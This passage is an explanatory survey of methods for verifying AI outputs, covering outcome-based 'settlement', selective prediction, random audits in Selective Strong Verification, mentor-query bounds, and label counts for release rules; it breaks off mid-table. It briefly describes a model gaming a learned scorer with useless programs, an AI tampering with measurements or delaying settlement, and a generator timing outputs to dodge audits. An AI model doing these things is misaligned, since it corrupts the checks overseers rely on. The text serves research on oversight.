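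A formal rule can still help. One of Yin's verifiers used the Alvarado score, which combines eight findings to assess the risk of appendicitis. When findings were missing, it calculated the range of possible scores. For one fictional patient the range was 3 to 8, so the verifier did not support a definite diagnosis. It applied the rule correctly, but confirming whether a real patient has appendicitis requires further evidence, such as findings from surgery.

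In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) propose using later real-world outcomes as the outside check, which they call *settlement*. A learned verifier first gives quick, provisional scores. Outcomes later settle some of the cases, and developers retrain the verifier on those cases.

They tried this while training a small language model to write Python programs. A simple learned scorer rated each program from features of its code, and the outcome was the program's result on real tests. The table shows average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, at the end of training.

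| How training scored the programs | Score used in training | Score on real tests |
|---|---|---|
| Learned scorer, never updated | 0.615 | 0.063 |
| Scorer updated with a language model's judgments | 0.530 | 0.288 |
| Scorer updated with test results | 0.528 | 0.397 |
| Real tests on every program | 0.460 | 0.460 |

Both updated scorers received labels for 10% of recent programs. With the scorer that was never updated, the model ended up writing very short, mostly useless programs that scored well. Test results worked better than the language model's judgments, which differed from the real scores by 0.32 on average. These figures come from one training run per method.

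The tests in this experiment ran quickly, but many real outcomes take months. If a verifier accepts 1,000 outputs a day, 1% of them are wrong, and outcomes take 90 days to arrive, it will have accepted about 900 wrong outputs before anyone sees the first outcome. The operator also can't count on the early outcomes to show how bad the problem is. Reddy M and Karmakar expected the scorer's errors on the tested sample to correlate with how much training had inflated its scores, but the rank correlation was only 0.06.

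Real-world outcomes also reveal some mistakes only by causing harm. An attack on another company showed OpenAI that its sandbox was unsafe. Other mistakes remain hidden. If a verifier wrongly rejects a bridge design, nobody builds the bridge or learns that it would have stood.

Reddy M and Karmakar acknowledge that settlement relocates trust rather than removing it. An AI system could tamper with the measurements, delay settlement or make only claims that are easy to settle. Some questions have no outcome to wait for, such as whether a poem is good or whether a different treatment would have worked better for the same patient. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, note that subjective tasks often lack specific, checkable errors that could settle a dispute.

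Real-world outcomes arrive after the decision, so they can't make a verifier right on every input, but they can supply labelled errors that help improve it or keep its error rate low.

### Who writes the specification

The impossibility results don't prevent automatic verification when correctness has a formal definition and each output comes with evidence that a program can check. Lean proofs, factorisations and programs with safety proofs all meet these conditions. No one has to take part in each decision, but someone has to choose the formal definition. Checking against real-world outcomes also requires someone to decide what counts as success and when to measure it.

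Automatic checking saves more human work when more outputs share a specification. A company can write a rule such as "never write outside this folder" once and apply it to every program it runs. Checking a collection of new theorems saves less work, because someone still has to read each theorem's statement, although nobody has to check the proofs by hand. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Mathlib already had a trusted statement, so a program could compare the two statements, but a new theorem may have no trusted statement to compare against.

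Eigner and colleagues propose that people make decisions at four points. A person states the claims and acceptance conditions before the run, reviews how the tools interpreted ambiguous claims, rules on any mismatches, and confirms unclear entries in the record of who decided what. In their small demonstration, the tools found two readings of an ambiguous claim, proved one and refuted the other. Both verdicts could be correct, but the author still had to say which reading they intended.

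## Theorems on when to escalate in an arbitrary stream

Many tasks have neither a formal specification nor an outcome that arrives in time, so a verifier for them must consult an expert on at least some cases. Escalating every case makes the verifier as reliable as the expert but saves no work. Several theorems describe how much it can reduce escalation when the stream of cases is arbitrary.

### Programs that decline to answer

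C. K. Chow's work on character recognition, begun in the 1950s, let a program refuse to classify a doubtful character for a fixed penalty. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) describes this work as the first analysis of the trade-off between refusals and errors. Researchers now call the approach *selective prediction*. In *learning to defer*, the refused cases go to an expert, and developers train the predictor and the deferral rule together (Shaikh, 2026, *Knowing When to Ask for Help*).

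A stricter version, called KWIK ("Knows What It Knows"), requires the learner never to be wrong. The learner may abstain, but should do so as rarely as possible. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) credits the framework to Li and colleagues in 2008, and *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) notes that it makes no assumption about the distribution of cases.

Suppose a verifier has 1,024 candidate rules, one of which is perfect. It accepts or rejects when all the remaining candidates agree, and escalates to an expert when they don't. Each escalation eliminates at least one candidate, so the verifier escalates at most 1,023 times on any stream and never gives a wrong verdict. The perfectly sound verifier that Balcan and colleagues study instead rejects whenever the candidates disagree, and can wrongly reject up to 1,023 times. Escalation replaces those errors with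 at most 1,023 questions for the expert.

Allowing a few mistakes reduces the number of questions. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) cites an algorithm that makes at most *k* mistakes and abstains at most (*k* + 1)*n*^(1/(*k* + 1)) times with *n* candidates. For 1,024 candidates and one permitted mistake, the limit is 64 abstentions. But the learner has to find out when it has made a mistake. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) points out that this version of KWIK needs the right answer after every case, even when the learner didn't abstain.

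The same paper studies a learner that sees the right answer only when it abstains, and compares it with the best rule in a given set, which may itself abstain regularly. Over *T* cases, the learner's mistakes and its abstentions beyond that rule's both grow roughly in proportion to √*T*. For a million cases, that means about a thousand of each, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the best rule abstains on 5% of cases forever, the learner can do the same and still meet this guarantee.

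### How Selective Strong Verification works

Kiyani and colleagues do without a list of candidate rules. Their method, Selective Strong Verification (SSV), needs a cheap score between 0 and 1 for each output and an expensive check that it can run when necessary. It assumes nothing about the stream, the generator or the quality of the score. For each output, SSV does the following:

1. It obtains the cheap score and compares it with two thresholds.
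2. If the score lies between the thresholds, it escalates and follows the verdict.
3. If the score is above the upper threshold, it usually accepts the output. With a small probability, such as 10%, it escalates instead. This is a *random audit*.
4. If the score is below the lower threshold, it usually rejects the output, again with random audits.
5. After every escalation, including audits, it uses the verdict to adjust the thresholds.

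The two thresholds come from a simpler problem in which the score equals the true probability that the output is correct. Suppose an expert check costs $5, a false acceptance $100 and a wrong rejection $25. At a score of *w*, accepting costs $100(1 − *w*) on average and rejecting costs $25*w*, so escalating is cheapest for scores between 0.2 and 0.95. Kiyani and colleagues prove that some two-threshold policy is always optimal for such scores.

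Shaikh derives a similar rule for a small model that can hand its task to a stronger one partway through an answer. Suppose the stronger model is right 90% of the time, handing over costs $5 and a wrong answer costs $100. At the last step, the small model should then hand over if its chance of being right is below 0.85. Shaikh also proves that the extra cost of an imperfect rule depends on how accurately the small model estimates that chance. A small model that is confident in a wrong answer will keep going when it should hand over.

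SSV learns the thresholds from verdicts, so it does not rely on the score's accuracy. Only wrong outputs move the upper threshold. Suppose the target is to accept at most 5% of wrong outputs, the step size is 0.05 and the audit probability is 10%. When an audit finds a wrong output above the upper threshold, that threshold rises by 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.1 = 0.475. When SSV escalates an output between the thresholds and the output is wrong, the upper threshold falls by 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025.

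Dividing by the audit probability makes up for the nine in ten false acceptances that the audits miss. On average, a wrong output that scores above the threshold raises it by 0.0475, 19 times as much as one that scores below lowers it. The rises and falls therefore cancel out when one wrong output in 20 scores above the threshold. Correct outputs move the lower threshold in the same way.

With these settings, one bad audit can stop automatic acceptance for a long time. An upper threshold of 0.9, for example, jumps to 1.375, and no score can exceed it until SSV has found about 150 more wrong outputs. Smaller steps make the thresholds steadier but slower to adapt.

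### Why some accepted outputs need checking

Without audits, SSV would have no record of its false acceptances, so nothing would cause it to raise the upper threshold if the score began to favor wrong outputs.

Kiyani and colleagues argue this informally and don't prove a lower bound on the number of audits. A version of the two-worlds argument shows that some audits are necessary. If a verifier never audits, the outputs it accepts without escalating could all be correct in one world and all wrong in another, with the same scores and verdicts in both. The argument fails only for verifiers that never accept without escalating and those whose designers can rule out the second world.

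Random audits distinguish the two worlds fairly quickly. With a 10% audit probability, audits have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the first 29 wrong outputs above the upper threshold. With a 1% audit probability, reaching the same chance takes 299 wrong outputs. The generator must not be able to predict the audits, or it could produce correct outputs whenever an audit was due and wrong ones otherwise.

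*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) gives a lower bound for a related problem, in which a filter labels each email as spam or legitimate and can ask the user for the right label. The filter's loss is the number of wrong labels plus the number of requests. Its excess loss is the difference between this and the loss of the better of two fixed policies, calling everything spam or calling everything legitimate. In the worst case, even the best filter's excess loss grows in proportion to *T*^(2/3), where *T* is the number of emails. For a million emails, that is on the order of 10,000. Requests and excess errors therefore can't both grow more slowly than *T*^(2/3), although the excess loss per email still tends to zero.

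How fast the excess cost grows depends on the cost of checking. Antos and colleagues also discuss an apple seller who can detect a rotten apple only by tasting it. Tasting costs something only if the apple was good, because a rotten one was worthless anyway. In this case, the excess cost grows only about as fast as √*T*. Escalation is closer to the email example, because an expert's time costs money whether the output is right or wrong. Neither result applies directly to SSV, which is designed to meet a target error rate and has a score available.

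### What the guarantee allows

Kiyani and colleagues' main theorem covers a stream of a given length. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of wrong outputs that SSV accepts is at most α + Δ, where α is the target and

Δ = (1 + 2η/*q*)/(η*N*) + √(2 ln(4/δ)/(*Nq*)) + ln(4/δ)/(3*Nq*).

Here *N* is the number of wrong outputs in the stream, η is the step size and *q* is the smallest audit probability. The same formula applies to wrong rejections, with *N* as the number of correct outputs. For 10,000 wrong outputs, a step size of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the three terms are:

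| Audit probability | First term | Second term | Third term | Added to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.004 | 0.094 | 0.001 | about 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.022 | 0.296 | 0.015 | about 0.33 |

With a target of 5%, the guaranteed error is therefore at most about 15% if SSV audits 10% of the outputs outside the thresholds, and at most about 38% if it audits 1%. The second term dominates the bound and depends on *Nq*, the average number of wrong outputs that audits would catch if every wrong output scored above the upper threshold. Reducing the added error to 0.01 with a 10% audit rate requires about 890,000 wrong outputs.

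The guarantee takes effect more slowly with a better generator, because *N* counts only wrong outputs. If 1% of outputs are wrong, it takes about 89 million outputs to collect 890,000 wrong ones. With 100 wrong outputs and 10% audits, Δ is greater than 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

The proof has a gap when the generator's next output depends on whether SSV escalated the last one, a case the theorem is supposed to allow. The proof bounds the sum of random audit errors as if *N* were a constant, but *N* is random in this case. Allowing for every possible value of *N* repairs the proof but weakens the guarantee. For a stream of 100,000 outputs, 10,000 of them wrong, the added error rises from 0.10 to about 0.19 with 10% audits, and from 0.33 to about 0.64 with 1% audits. A more careful repair would probably increase it less.

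Even with the repair, the theorem bounds only the average error over the stream, not the error on each input. Suppose 4% of the wrong outputs concern tax law, and the score is high for all of them. SSV could accept all of these, catch every other wrong output, and still meet a 5% target. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which arises because SSV bases its decisions on the score alone.

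The theorem doesn't limit how often SSV escalates either. If the scores are random numbers unrelated to correctness, and both error targets are 5%, SSV can accept about 5% of outputs and reject about 5%, but it has to escalate the other 90%.

### Tests on puzzles and mathematics problems

Kiyani and colleagues tested SSV on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. GPT-4o-mini proposed one digit at a time, and another language model, DeepSeek-Chat, scored each digit. Escalated digits went to a program that compared them with the puzzle's unique solution. The table shows the results with the same target for false acceptances and wrong rejections.

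| Method | Puzzles solved | Expensive checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Never check | 33.6% | 0 |
| SSV, 20% target | 36.2% | 0.76 |
| SSV, 10% target | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| SSV, 5% target | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| SSV, 1% target | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| SSV, 0.1% target | 43.1% | 3.31 |
| Always check | 44.2% | 5.32 |

With a 1% target, SSV solved nearly as many puzzles as constant checking and needed 46% fewer checks. Even constant checking solved fewer than half the puzzles, because a check can block a wrong digit but can't supply the right one.

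The saving was smaller on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics questions. SSV used 2 strong checks per problem, 29% fewer than the 2.8 used when checking everything, and its accuracy was 60% instead of 63.5%. The weak check's score was less informative on these problems, with an AUC of 0.74 compared with 0.88 on the easy ones, so more outputs fell between the thresholds.

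SSV's error rates stayed much closer to their targets than the theorem requires. With a 5% target, it accepted between 4.7% and 5.3% of wrong answers across the three difficulty levels. Kiyani and colleagues varied the step size and starting threshold by difficulty level and target, so an operator who uses one fixed setting might not do as well.

These experiments used no human verdicts. On MATH, the expensive check was GPT-4o comparing each answer with the known solution, which a new question wouldn't have. The results therefore show how much checking SSV can avoid when the expensive check is nearly always right. Human reviewers make mistakes, but the theorem treats the expensive check's verdict as the truth.

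In *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, Hajihashemi and Shen (2026) describe a successor called OMVV, which chooses among several cheap verifiers instead of relying on a single cheap score. It picks one cheap verifier for each output and gradually favors those with the best balance of cost and accuracy. Each cheap verifier has its own pair of thresholds. Hajihashemi and Shen tested OMVV with two small language models as verifiers, on four sets of questions in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, with both error targets at 20%.

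OMVV accepted between 14% and 20% of wrong answers and escalated 15% to 25% of all answers. SSV with only one of the small models accepted between 26% and 84% of wrong answers, well over the target. The streams were short, with 200 to 600 questions and five answers to each, and on such streams the theorem allows large overshoots. OMVV also used a better score, which took into account how many of the other four answers to a question agreed with the one being judged. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing between verifiers. Hajihashemi and Shen's error guarantee has the same form as SSV's, and its proof has the same gap. The gap matters in their method even on a fixed stream, because the number of wrong outputs each cheap verifier receives is random.

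### When a single mistake can be irreparable

A target error rate is little help if one false acceptance can do permanent damage. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that must avoid such mistakes and can ask a mentor. At each step the agent sees an input and either acts or asks. If it asks, it learns what the mentor would do and does the same. For a verifier, the input is a case, the actions are accepting and rejecting, and the mentor is the expert.

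Each action's payoff is the probability that it doesn't cause a catastrophe. The agent aims to maximize the *product* of its payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. *Regret* is the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret, not just the average per step, to approach zero as the number of steps *T* grows. They also want the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero.

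The first theorem shows that this is impossible without further assumptions. If the share of questions tends to zero, then in the worst case the regret tends to 1, so the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof relies on many small risks adding up. Suppose the agent takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions, and the possible inputs are divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one action carries no risk and the other carries a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 20,000. The agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer about one. It never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess there. If it guesses wrong half the time, it makes about 450,000 risky choices with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 1 in 77,000.

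The inputs in this proof are independent random draws, not chosen by an adversary, and the agent may even know them in advance. The problem is hard because the safe actions can follow any pattern from one section to the next. Plaut and colleagues therefore make two assumptions to restrict these patterns.

The first is that the mentor follows a rule from a known class that the agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. On an arbitrary stream, the class must have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, meaning that some learner makes a bounded number of mistakes on any stream if it is given the right answer after each prediction. A list of 1,024 rules meets this condition, since a learner that follows the majority of the rules that still fit the past answers makes at most ten mistakes.

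Some very simple classes don't meet this condition. Suppose the right rule is to accept a case when some measurement is below an unknown cut-off between 0 and 1. An adversary can always pick a case between the highest value known to be acceptable and the lowest known to be unacceptable, so the number of mistakes has no limit. For such classes, Plaut and colleagues use a weaker condition, a finite *VC dimension*, and assume that the stream doesn't concentrate too heavily on small sets of inputs.

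The second assumption is *local generalization*, which means that the mentor's action in one case is nearly as good in any similar case. Formally, if an agent facing input *x* uses the mentor's action for another input *x*′ instead of the mentor's action for *x*, the payoff changes by at most *L* times the distance between *x* and *x*′, where *L* is a constant.

Local generalization may be hard to satisfy when the cases are AI outputs. Changing one digit in a financial answer can make it wrong, although the two texts are almost identical. Plaut and colleagues reply that a suitable way of describing the cases only has to exist, and that the agent only needs to recognise unfamiliar cases. But a suitable description would have to place right and wrong answers far apart, and for many tasks that may be about as difficult as verifying the answers.

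The agent asks the mentor at random with a small probability, much as SSV runs audits, and uses the answers to learn the mentor's rule. It also asks when the current case is far from every earlier case in which it asked and the mentor took the action the agent is now considering. The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the questions about unfamiliar cases limit how dangerous each mistake can be.

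### How slowly the questions become rarer

Under these assumptions, the 2024 paper proves that the regret and the share of questions both tend to zero. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the share of questions falls as *T*^(−1/(4*n* + 2)), where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a case.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) improves this to *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)), in exchange for a bound on regret that falls slightly more slowly. The table gives the share of questions for a million steps, again without constants and logarithms.

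| Dimensions | 2024 bound | 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |

With ten dimensions, even the newer bound doesn't reach 10% until the agent has taken 10²² steps. Numerical representations of text often have hundreds of dimensions, so the theorem guarantees no useful saving for them. These are worst-case bounds, and an agent whose cases vary in only a few ways could do much better.

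Part of the improvement comes from a simple way to learn from random questions. Any learner that makes at most *M* mistakes when it hears the right answer every time will make at most *M*/*p* on average if it hears the answer with probability *p* on each case and ignores the rest. It learns only from the mistakes that the questions reveal. There are at most *M* of these, and it makes about 1/*p* mistakes for each one revealed. With 1,024 candidate rules, one of them perfect, and an expert who judges a random 10% of cases, the learner makes at most 100 mistakes on average, however long the stream.

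The 2024 algorithm instead used a result from *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024), which also covers cases where no candidate is perfect. For the same example, that result allows about 1,400 mistakes.

The 2024 paper left open whether an agent can earn high rewards, as well as avoid catastrophe, when some actions have permanent effects. This is difficult because an untried action might lead to high or low rewards forever, and the agent can't find out which without taking the risk. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues also prove that an agent with a mentor can earn nearly as much per step as the mentor, while the share of steps on which it asks for help tends to zero. Two earlier results of this kind assumed a finite number of situations, so the agent could eventually ask about every one.

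### Can escalation ever stop?

The answer depends mostly on what the designer can assume about the right verdicts.

| Method | Assumptions | Guarantee | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KWIK with a finite list of rules | One rule on the list is perfect | No wrong verdicts | Stops after a limited number of cases |
| SSV (Kiyani and colleagues) | The expensive check is right, and the generator can't predict the audits | The share of wrong outputs accepted stays close to a target or below it | Audits continue, and other escalations depend on the score |
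| Asking a mentor (Plaut and colleagues) | The mentor's rule is learnable, and similar cases need similar actions | The chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's | The share of questions tends to zero, but their number keeps growing |

SSV's audits can become rarer on longer streams, because its formula only requires the number of wrong outputs multiplied by the audit probability to be large. On a stream of a billion outputs with a tenth of them wrong, auditing 0.1% adds only about 0.01 to the target error, though that could still mean up to a million audits. Escalations of outputs that score between the thresholds may not become rarer, because SSV adjusts its thresholds but doesn't improve the score.

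Rare audits also detect changes slowly. At an audit rate of 0.1%, about 3,000 wrong outputs must score above the upper threshold before there is a 95% chance of catching one. If the generator starts making a new kind of error that the score misses, SSV will accept many of these errors before the threshold moves. Plaut and colleagues' agent asks the mentor at once if the new cases look unfamiliar, but it may not ask if they closely resemble cases it has already asked about. It also relies on the mentor's rule staying the same. If a company changes its policy on what to accept, the old answers can mislead the agent until random questions reveal the change.

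A verifier with a finite list of candidate rules can stop escalating because it assumes the list includes the perfect rule. If the list doesn't, the remaining candidates can all give the same wrong verdict, and the verifier can't detect the error without audits.

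## Theorems on how many human labels are needed before release

If a company's future cases come from the same fixed distribution as its past ones, it can do much of the checking in advance. Experts label a sample of outputs, and a statistical test based on those labels determines which outputs the system may release without review. Experts review the rest. This procedure guarantees that released outputs are rarely wrong, and its main burden is the number of labels required.

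### From one release rule to thirty

Suppose a company will tolerate errors in at most 5% of the answers it releases and is considering one release rule, such as "release an answer once the verifier scores it 1.00". Experts label a random sample of the answers this rule would release. If the rule's true error rate were 5% or more, the chance of finding no errors among *R* answers would be at most 0.95ᴿ. This bound is 5.1% for 58 answers and 4.8% for 59, so if the experts find no errors in 59 answers, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that the rule's error rate is below 5%.

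If the experts find errors, the company needs more labels: 93 with one error, 124 with two and 153 with three. A stricter limit also raises the number. Even if the experts find no errors, a 1% limit takes 299 labels and a 0.1% limit takes 2,995.

Cho and Sun apply this test, known as an exact binomial test, to their system for financial questions. They combine three score thresholds (0.90, 0.95 and 1.00) with limits of one to ten rounds, giving 30 possible rules. Testing each rule separately at the 5% level would be too lenient, because if all 30 had an error rate of exactly 5% and the tests were independent, the chance of approving at least one could reach 79%.

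They therefore divide the 5% among the rules in advance, using the weighted Holm method. Each of the three ten-round rules gets a ninth of it, or 0.56%, and each of the 27 shorter rules gets 0.12%. With no errors, a ten-round rule needs 102 labels and a shorter one 131. When the test approves a rule, it redistributes that rule's share among the remaining rules, which then need fewer labels.

The whole procedure has four steps:

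1. Draw a question, pick one of the three thresholds at random, and run the workflow until an answer passes or the tenth round ends.
2. If an answer passes, have an expert label it. Repeat until the experts have supplied a fixed number of labels.
3. Test all 30 rules.
4. Deploy the approved rule that releases the largest share of answers, and escalate every question it doesn't release. If the test approves no rule, escalate everything.

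One label can count towards several rules. If an answer first passes in round four, every rule with the same threshold and a limit of at least four rounds would release it, so its label counts towards all of them. The label can't count towards rules with other thresholds, because a different answer might have passed first.

Cho and Sun prove that this procedure has a probability of at most δ of choosing a rule whose error rate exceeds the tolerance, where δ is the allowance that the test divides among the rules. The proof doesn't assume that the verifier's scores are informative.

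### Why scores cannot replace labels

A company can count how many answers pass without asking an expert. Lowering the threshold or allowing more rounds never reduces that number, but the error rate can rise or fall. Cho and Sun show this in an example with three equally common tasks, where the generator's answers are right in rounds one and three and wrong in round two. The table shows which answer each threshold releases, given the scores in their example.

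| Threshold | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Round 1, right | Round 2, wrong | Round 3, right | 1/3 |
| 0.50 | Round 2, wrong | Round 2, wrong | Round 3, right | 2/3 |
| 0.75 | Round 3, right | Round 3, right | Round 3, right | 0 |

All three rules release an answer to every task, so they have the same automation rate. As the threshold rises, the error rate first doubles and then falls to zero.

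Extra rounds also raised the error rate on the harder financial questions at one threshold and lowered it at another. With a threshold of 0.90, a second round raised the error rate by about one percentage point, to 14.44%. With a threshold of 1.00, the first round released 32 answers, two of them wrong, and the next nine rounds added 238 answers with two more errors.

### A lower bound on expert labels

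Cho and Sun also prove that no cleverer procedure can avoid the need for labels. Their lower bound covers procedures that run the AI as often as they like, choose which answers to label as they go, and use the full history of scores. Let Δ be the margin between the tolerated error rate and the workflow's true error rate. Let δ be the permitted chance of approving a rule that is too error-prone, and η the permitted chance of failing to reach the desired automation rate. Any procedure that meets both limits in every case needs at least on the order of

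[log(1/δ) + log(1/η)] / Δ²

labels. The proof is a version of the two-worlds argument that counts labels. Take a very large pool of questions. The generator always gives the same answer, and the verifier always gives it a perfect score. In the good world, the share of wrong answers is just below the tolerance minus Δ. In the bad world, it is just above the tolerance. The wrong answers are scattered at random, so the AI's records look identical in both worlds and only labels can tell them apart.

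The procedure must usually release answers in the good world and rarely in the bad one. Each label gives a little information about which world is the actual one, and it gives less when the two error rates are closer. Keeping a record of which labelled answers were wrong doesn't help, because almost all the questions in the pool remain unlabelled.

The proof gives explicit numbers. With a 5% tolerance and both δ and η at 5%, they are:

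| True error rate | Minimum number of labels |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | about 330 |
| 4% | about 2,350 |
| 4.5% | about 9,700 |

Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. Cho and Sun's simulations with a 10% tolerance showed the same pattern. Their method needed 600 labels when the margin was five percentage points and 16,300 when it was one.

This is a worst-case bound. In practice, scores are usually somewhat informative about correctness, and a company that already knew how informative they were could use fewer labels. But it would normally need labels to learn that.

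Cho and Sun describe their method as optimal because its label requirement grows with the margin and the confidence levels at the same rate as the lower bound, but the constants differ greatly. For a rule like the one they deployed, with a 1.2% error rate and 25% automation, the formula in their proof guarantees success only after more than 12 million labels, although a few thousand were enough in practice.

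### What 5,000 labels bought

In the main case study, Cho and Sun set the tolerance at 5% and δ at 10%. They ran the procedure 30 times for each number of labels and tested the chosen rules on the same 1,000 held-out questions. Average automation rose from 2.50% with 1,000 labels to 24.17% with 5,000, while about 1.20% of released answers were wrong throughout.

The average combines runs with all-or-nothing results. With 1,000 labels, the test approved a rule in three of the 30 runs and escalated every question in the other 27. With 5,000 labels, it approved the same rule in 29 runs. That rule releases an answer once it scores 1.00 in any of ten rounds, and it automated 25% of the held-out questions. The extra labels made approval more likely but didn't improve the system. The error rate barely changed because it was calculated from almost the same answers each time. Three of the 250 answers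 released by this rule were wrong, which supports a true error rate below about 3% at 95% confidence.

Most of the labels probably went to rules that failed. If nearly every question eventually passes the two lower thresholds, only about 600 of the 5,000 labels concern the strict rule. This would also explain why no run on the harder questions approved any rule at the 5% tolerance, even with 800 labels. About 70 of those labels would concern the strict rule, which needs 88 with δ at 10%, even if the experts find no errors. With the tolerance raised to 10%, the strict rule needs 43 labels, and 22 of the 30 runs approved it.

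If judging an answer takes an expert as long as answering the question, and the system handles a quarter of questions alone, then 5,000 labels take as much expert time as the system saves over the next 20,000 questions. It takes fewer questions to recover that time if the experts would have had to answer the pilot questions anyway.

The guarantee also assumes that every label is correct. In this study, an AI model checked the automatic grader's verdicts against the financial reports, and a researcher settled unclear cases. This review changed 45,275 of the 84,950 verdicts from wrong to right and 190 from right to wrong. If experts overlooked a third of all errors, a rule with a measured error rate of 5% would have a true rate of 7.5%. Cho and Sun also dropped 377 questions because the review couldn't establish a reliable answer. A deployed system would receive such questions too and might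 release answers to them.

### When an AI judge can stand in for some of the labels

Another way to save expert time is to have an AI judge score many outputs and use a few human labels to correct the judge's bias. *Prediction-powered inference* does this to estimate how often a model is right. Suppose a judge accepts 88% of 100,000 answers. Experts then label a random 500 of them, and their acceptance rate is three percentage points lower than the judge's on the same 500. The corrected estimate is 85%.

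*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows how many human labels a judge can save. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, *n* human labels are worth at most *n*/(1 − ρ²) labels without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Each label is therefore worth at most 1.33 labels when the correlation is 0.5, and at most 5.3 when it is 0.9.

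Their main theorem says that the factor is at most two under these conditions:

- Both the true verdict and the judge's verdict are simply right or wrong.
- The human labels are independent random draws from the cases of interest.
- The estimate is unbiased and uses only the verdicts, not the content of the questions.
- The judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are.

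The last condition means that the new model is at least as good at its task as the judge is at judging it. Suppose the model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the goal is to estimate its 10% error rate. The table shows three possible judges.

| Judge | Wrong verdicts | ρ² | Value of one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 5 wrong answers and rejects 5 right ones | 10 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| Catches every wrong answer but rejects 10 right ones | 10 | 0.44 | 1.8 |
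| Catches every wrong answer but rejects 2 right ones | 2 | 0.81 | 5.4 |

The first two judges make as many mistakes as the model, so their mistaken verdicts make even the best pattern of rejections less informative. The third judge makes a fifth as many mistakes as the model, so the limit does not apply to it. Dorner and colleagues prove that, with a judge that makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, each human label is worth at most 2/ε labels used without a judge.

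A judge that often agrees with experts doesn't necessarily reduce the number of human labels needed. In this example, a judge that accepts 90% of answers at random would agree with the truth 82% of the time and have no bias on average. But its verdicts would be uncorrelated with the true ones, so using them wouldn't reduce the number of labels needed.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest factor by which several judges could reduce the number of human labels needed on two public benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions) and MT-Bench (comparisons of chatbot answers). The factor stayed below two except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased it a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor slightly exceeded two for a model about 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for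 a stronger model.

The theorem concerns estimates of average accuracy, but correlation matters for release rules too. Every answer that Cho and Sun's strict rule releases has a score of 1.00, so within that group the scores have no correlation with correctness and can't reduce the number of labels needed to estimate the rule's error rate. A different judge could help, but only about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong, and the judge's own error rate would have to be lower than that to exceed the factor of two.

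Labelling only selected cases can also cut costs. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a test that decides between two possible rates, such as 5% and 10% of outputs being unsafe. For each item, the procedure can ask the AI, ask a person, or ask the AI and then a person, and it stops once the evidence is strong enough. In the paper's numerical example, it cost up to 39% less than the cheaper of all-human and all-AI testing. The procedure requires knowing how the AI's verdicts relate to the truth. If this isn't known in advance, the company must first collect a pilot sample judged by both the AI and people.

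### Guaranteeing agreement with people

Some outputs can be checked only against people's preferences because they have no correct answer. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) uses language models to judge which of two responses people would prefer, and guarantees a chosen rate of agreement with human verdicts. "Escalate" in the title means passing a case to a stronger model, not to a person.

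To measure the judge model's confidence, the method shows it a few examples of one annotator's past choices and asks it to predict that annotator's verdict on a new pair of responses. It repeats this for up to five annotators and averages the probabilities. If the five predictions give response A probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, the judge picks A with a confidence of 0.8. The method doesn't use the model's stated confidence or the probability it assigns to its own verdict because both were too high, even for GPT-4.

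On one set of chatbot answers, this reduced GPT-4's average gap between confidence and actual agreement from 0.217 to 0.095. Examples with random verdicts reduced the gap to 0.113, so most of the improvement didn't come from imitating real annotators.

A case then goes to a chain of judges, starting with Mistral-7B, a small and cheap model. If Mistral-7B's confidence is below its threshold, the case goes to GPT-3.5, and if GPT-3.5's confidence is also too low, to GPT-4. If GPT-4's confidence is too low as well, the system abstains.

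Jung and colleagues set the thresholds with about 500 human verdicts. For each judge, they start at a very high threshold and lower it step by step. At each step they calculate an upper limit on the rate of disagreement with people, and they stop before that limit exceeds the target. Cho and Sun divide δ among rules, but Jung and colleagues only have to divide it among judges, not thresholds, because they test each judge's thresholds in an order fixed in advance and stop at the first failure. With δ at 10% and three judges, each judge gets 3.3%, so a judge needs at least 21 confident verdicts with no disagreements to support 85% agreement.

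The table shows averages over 1,000 random splits of each dataset. GPT-4 judging every case met none of these targets in any split.

| Dataset | Target agreement | Cases judged | Splits that met the target | Judged cases settled without GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
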